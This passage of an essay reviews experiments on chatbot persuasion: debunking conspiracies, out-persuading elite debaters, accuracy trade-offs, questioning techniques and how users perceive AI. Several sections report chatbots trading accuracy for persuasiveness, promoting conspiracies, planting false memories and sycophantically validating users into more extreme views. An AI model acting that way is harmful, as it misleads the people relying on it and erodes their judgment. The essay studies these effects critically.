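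Boissin, Costello and Alonso tested this in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people. A language model made all the arguments, but the researchers told some participants that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. They also varied whether it wrote in a humanlike, conversational tone. Participants became less confident in their conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, with no significant differences between the versions. In PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Esther Boissin said that people seemed to respond to the content of the arguments rather than the label on the source.

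Labels also made no difference to how persuasive short political messages were. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI wrote it, and others that a human expert did. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average with either label. Most participants believed the label, so the result isn't simply due to people ignoring it.

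One study, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, concluded instead that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI, which would make the AI label a small handicap. None of these studies supports Duke's suggestion that the label is an advantage.

This is good evidence that a speaker can change someone's mind with facts without seeming like a believer, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of challenge. Nemeth's experiments, where the label did matter, measured original thinking rather than changes of mind. People might accept evidence from anyone but look for new angles only when they think their opponent is sincere. Also, nobody in Boissin's experiment thought the speaker was just playing devil's advocate. An "AI tool" that argues against a conspiracy theory may seem to be reporting what it has found. A parent might react differently to a chatbot that said it was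 disagreeing because someone had told it to.

### Persuasion by volume

Political questions are usually harder to settle than conspiracy theories, which have an unusual amount of evidence available against them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

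Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their experiences and listen without judging, was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than one point. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

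Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instructions and extra training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones and use doubtful ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same lead researcher, compared models with ordinary members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or to a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The table gives the average change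 in attitude compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Change in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results, but slowing the AI down closed the gap. A debater typically wrote 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote almost 300 words at once. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, it used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

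Sounding convinced doesn't explain the AI's advantage. An earlier study linked a model's success to emphatic words, but in this study the AI used fewer of them than people did. It also hedged less, and controlling for both differences did not reduce its advantage. An opponent's conviction may still matter in face-to-face arguments, which these experiments didn't test.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, which had been 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. This is a much steeper decline than Costello and colleagues found for conspiracy theories, though they waited only two months, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that someone who learns that their main piece of evidence was false can no longer rely on it, whereas an attitude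 to a policy depends on many considerations, most of which come back to mind later.

### Correcting people and misleading them

To persuade someone is to move them towards your position. To correct them is to move them towards the truth, and a persuader does this only when their position is right. Suppose a chatbot moves people by e points towards whatever it argues for, and is right in a share s of cases. On average it moves them towards the truth by:

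e × s − e × (1 − s) = e(2s − 1)

A more persuasive chatbot can improve people's beliefs less if it is also less accurate. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that moves people by 12 points and is right 80% of the time improves their beliefs by 7.2 points on average, since its wrong arguments move them away from the truth. A version that moves them by 16 points but is right only 65% of the time improves their beliefs by 4.8 points.

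The formula assumes that a chatbot is as persuasive when it is wrong as when it is right. A 2026 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues suggests that this can be nearly true. They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, and told the model to argue for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the conspiracy about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy more favourably than the one that debunked it. But the model was much less able to promote conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a later conversation with a debunking model reversed the increase in belief.

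People can't be relied on to notice when a persuader makes false claims. In their 2026 study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and both made people feel they had learned a lot. The AI models' accuracy ranged from better than the human persuaders' to far worse.

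A chatbot can mislead people without arguing. In an experiment reported by NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site, 180 people read an article and then either discussed it with a chatbot, read an AI summary of it or did neither. Some of the chatbots and summaries included false details. People who had talked to a misleading chatbot later had the most false memories of the article and the fewest true ones, and they were less confident even about the details they remembered correctly. The misleading summaries had no clear effect. Each group had only 36 people, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the result fits the finding that conversation is more persuasive than a written message.

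If the chatbot supplies a dozen findings about learning styles and the parent drops the plan, the change is for the better, because the research does count against matching teaching to learning styles. But a chatbot that a quiz company had set up to defend learning styles might have moved the parent just as far the other way with a dozen misleading or invented findings, and the parent could have felt equally well informed. Asking for one or two studies and looking them up would help, because the chatbot could then no longer persuade through the number of findings it supplies.

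### When the chatbot agrees

A sycophantic chatbot can also make people surer of what they already think. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

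Steve Rathje and colleagues found the same for politics later that year, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged them made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. The agreeable chatbot did this mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed talking to it mainly because it validated them. A chatbot could therefore strengthen the parent's belief in visual learning without complimenting them, by listing only the studies that seem to support it.

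Participants in Rathje's experiments also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The parent may therefore think a chatbot is neutral if it builds on the idea of learning styles and opinionated if it questions that idea, regardless of what the chatbot says about having opinions.

The persuasion trials are limited evidence of how people respond to a chatbot's objections at home. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone at home can close the window after the first objection or switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. In Rathje's experiments, people who could choose preferred the agreeable chatbots. A challenge might therefore work well on people who stay for it but reach few of those who need it.

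### Chatbots that ask questions

A chatbot can ask people why they believe something instead of arguing with them. In one such approach, street epistemology, the questioner explores how someone came to a belief and how reliable that method is. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested this with a survey of 2,036 Americans. The chatbot asked believers in a conspiracy theory for their reasons and then for their doubts, and gave them no facts. Other believers wrote down either their reasons or their doubts.

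Belief weakened in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so the chatbot did no better than a blank box. It is also hard to tell how much any of the tasks achieved, because no group just rated the theory twice. The researchers chose a theory that each person had rated highly and asked for a second rating immediately afterwards. High ratings are partly due to chance, so the second would tend to be lower even without a task.

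Another group wrote about their doubts over ordinary food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief weakened about as much. If questioning lowers confidence in everything, it doesn't correct anyone, and it could make the parent doubt a good plan as easily as a bad one. People who said that being accurate about the claim was extremely important to them did not change significantly, perhaps because they were already confident that they were accurate.

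To find out whether a chatbot improves someone's thinking, researchers need a task with right answers or some later test. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether arguments about divisive topics were logically sound. Some received an explanation from an AI system that was always right, while others received the same information as a question. The people who got questions were better at spotting flawed arguments than those who got explanations or no help, perhaps because they had to do the last step themselves. Of the trials here, this is the clearest case of a machine's questions making people reason better, but it used short, isolated arguments rather than beliefs that people were attached to.

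In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested a chatbot that played devil's advocate. Groups made decisions with the help of an AI model's recommendation, and the chatbot sometimes argued against that recommendation. The chatbot showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on the recommendation, and it didn't add much to their workload. How well groups judge this is a better outcome to measure than whether they change their minds, since a group that rejected every recommendation would also have changed its mind often.

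The most encouraging result about lasting habits of thought comes from *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. People who suspected a plot behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump had a five-turn conversation with a chatbot. Afterwards, their belief in a plot was 0.38 standard deviations lower than in the control groups. After a second attempt two months later, they were half as likely as the control groups to believe conspiracy theories about that event, though the conversation couldn't have mentioned it.

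The model had few facts to use because the investigation had only just begun. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes how the model asked people to examine their reasoning, admitted when it had too little information to reach a conclusion, and suggested credible sources. One comparison group had read a sheet of 15 facts about the event, so information alone doesn't explain the difference. An analysis of the conversations suggested that the model succeeded partly by encouraging critical thinking and caution. Perhaps people learned to wait for evidence, or perhaps they learned something narrower, such as that theories about shootings tend to be wrong. We would know more if the researchers had also checked whether participants still accepted a surprising story about a second event when the story turned out to be true.

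### What people think they are talking to

Users may not see a chatbot as having a view of its own. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 470 Americans in November 2024 to rate from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Some had first watched a five-minute video that presented the models as machines, as tools or as companions.

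People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings on average (2.76) than everyone else (2.40). The effect was clear for capacities related to thinking and feeling, but not for bodily ones such as getting tired. It remained when the researchers left out the capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not have this effect, which suggests that people already thought of chatbots roughly as machines or tools.

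Ordinary users also gave much higher ratings to the group of capacities that included "knowing things" and "remembering things" (4.60 on average) than to the group that included "holding beliefs" (1.75). Many philosophers wouldn't separate knowledge from belief this way, because on the usual view anyone who knows something also believes it. Many participants seem to have thought of a language model more as a reference book, which we might say "knows" the date of a battle, than as someone with convictions.

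People who watched the tool video trusted the models' answers more (4.77 out of 7) than those who watched the companion video (4.31), so seeing more of a mind in the model didn't make people trust it more. People may trust a chatbot they think of as a tool the way they trust a calculator, without asking whether it is sincere. This trust can be a mistake. In a second experiment with 604 people, Chen and colleagues showed participants answers to factual questions from an invented chatbot called Theta, and some of the answers contradicted themselves. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to go along with the inconsistent answers, perhaps because a reminder of how the system works kept them alert.

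None of these experiments tested the sentence "I have no opinions, but". The nearest comparison is a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which an AI system began some of its answers to medical questions with words such as "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with those answers less often, had less confidence in them and answered more questions correctly themselves. That disclaimer helps people judge how likely the answer is to be wrong. Telling the parent that the chatbot has no opinions doesn't help them judge the evidence on learning styles. They might still discount the correction because the sentence sounds like a hedge, or trust it more because it sounds impartial.
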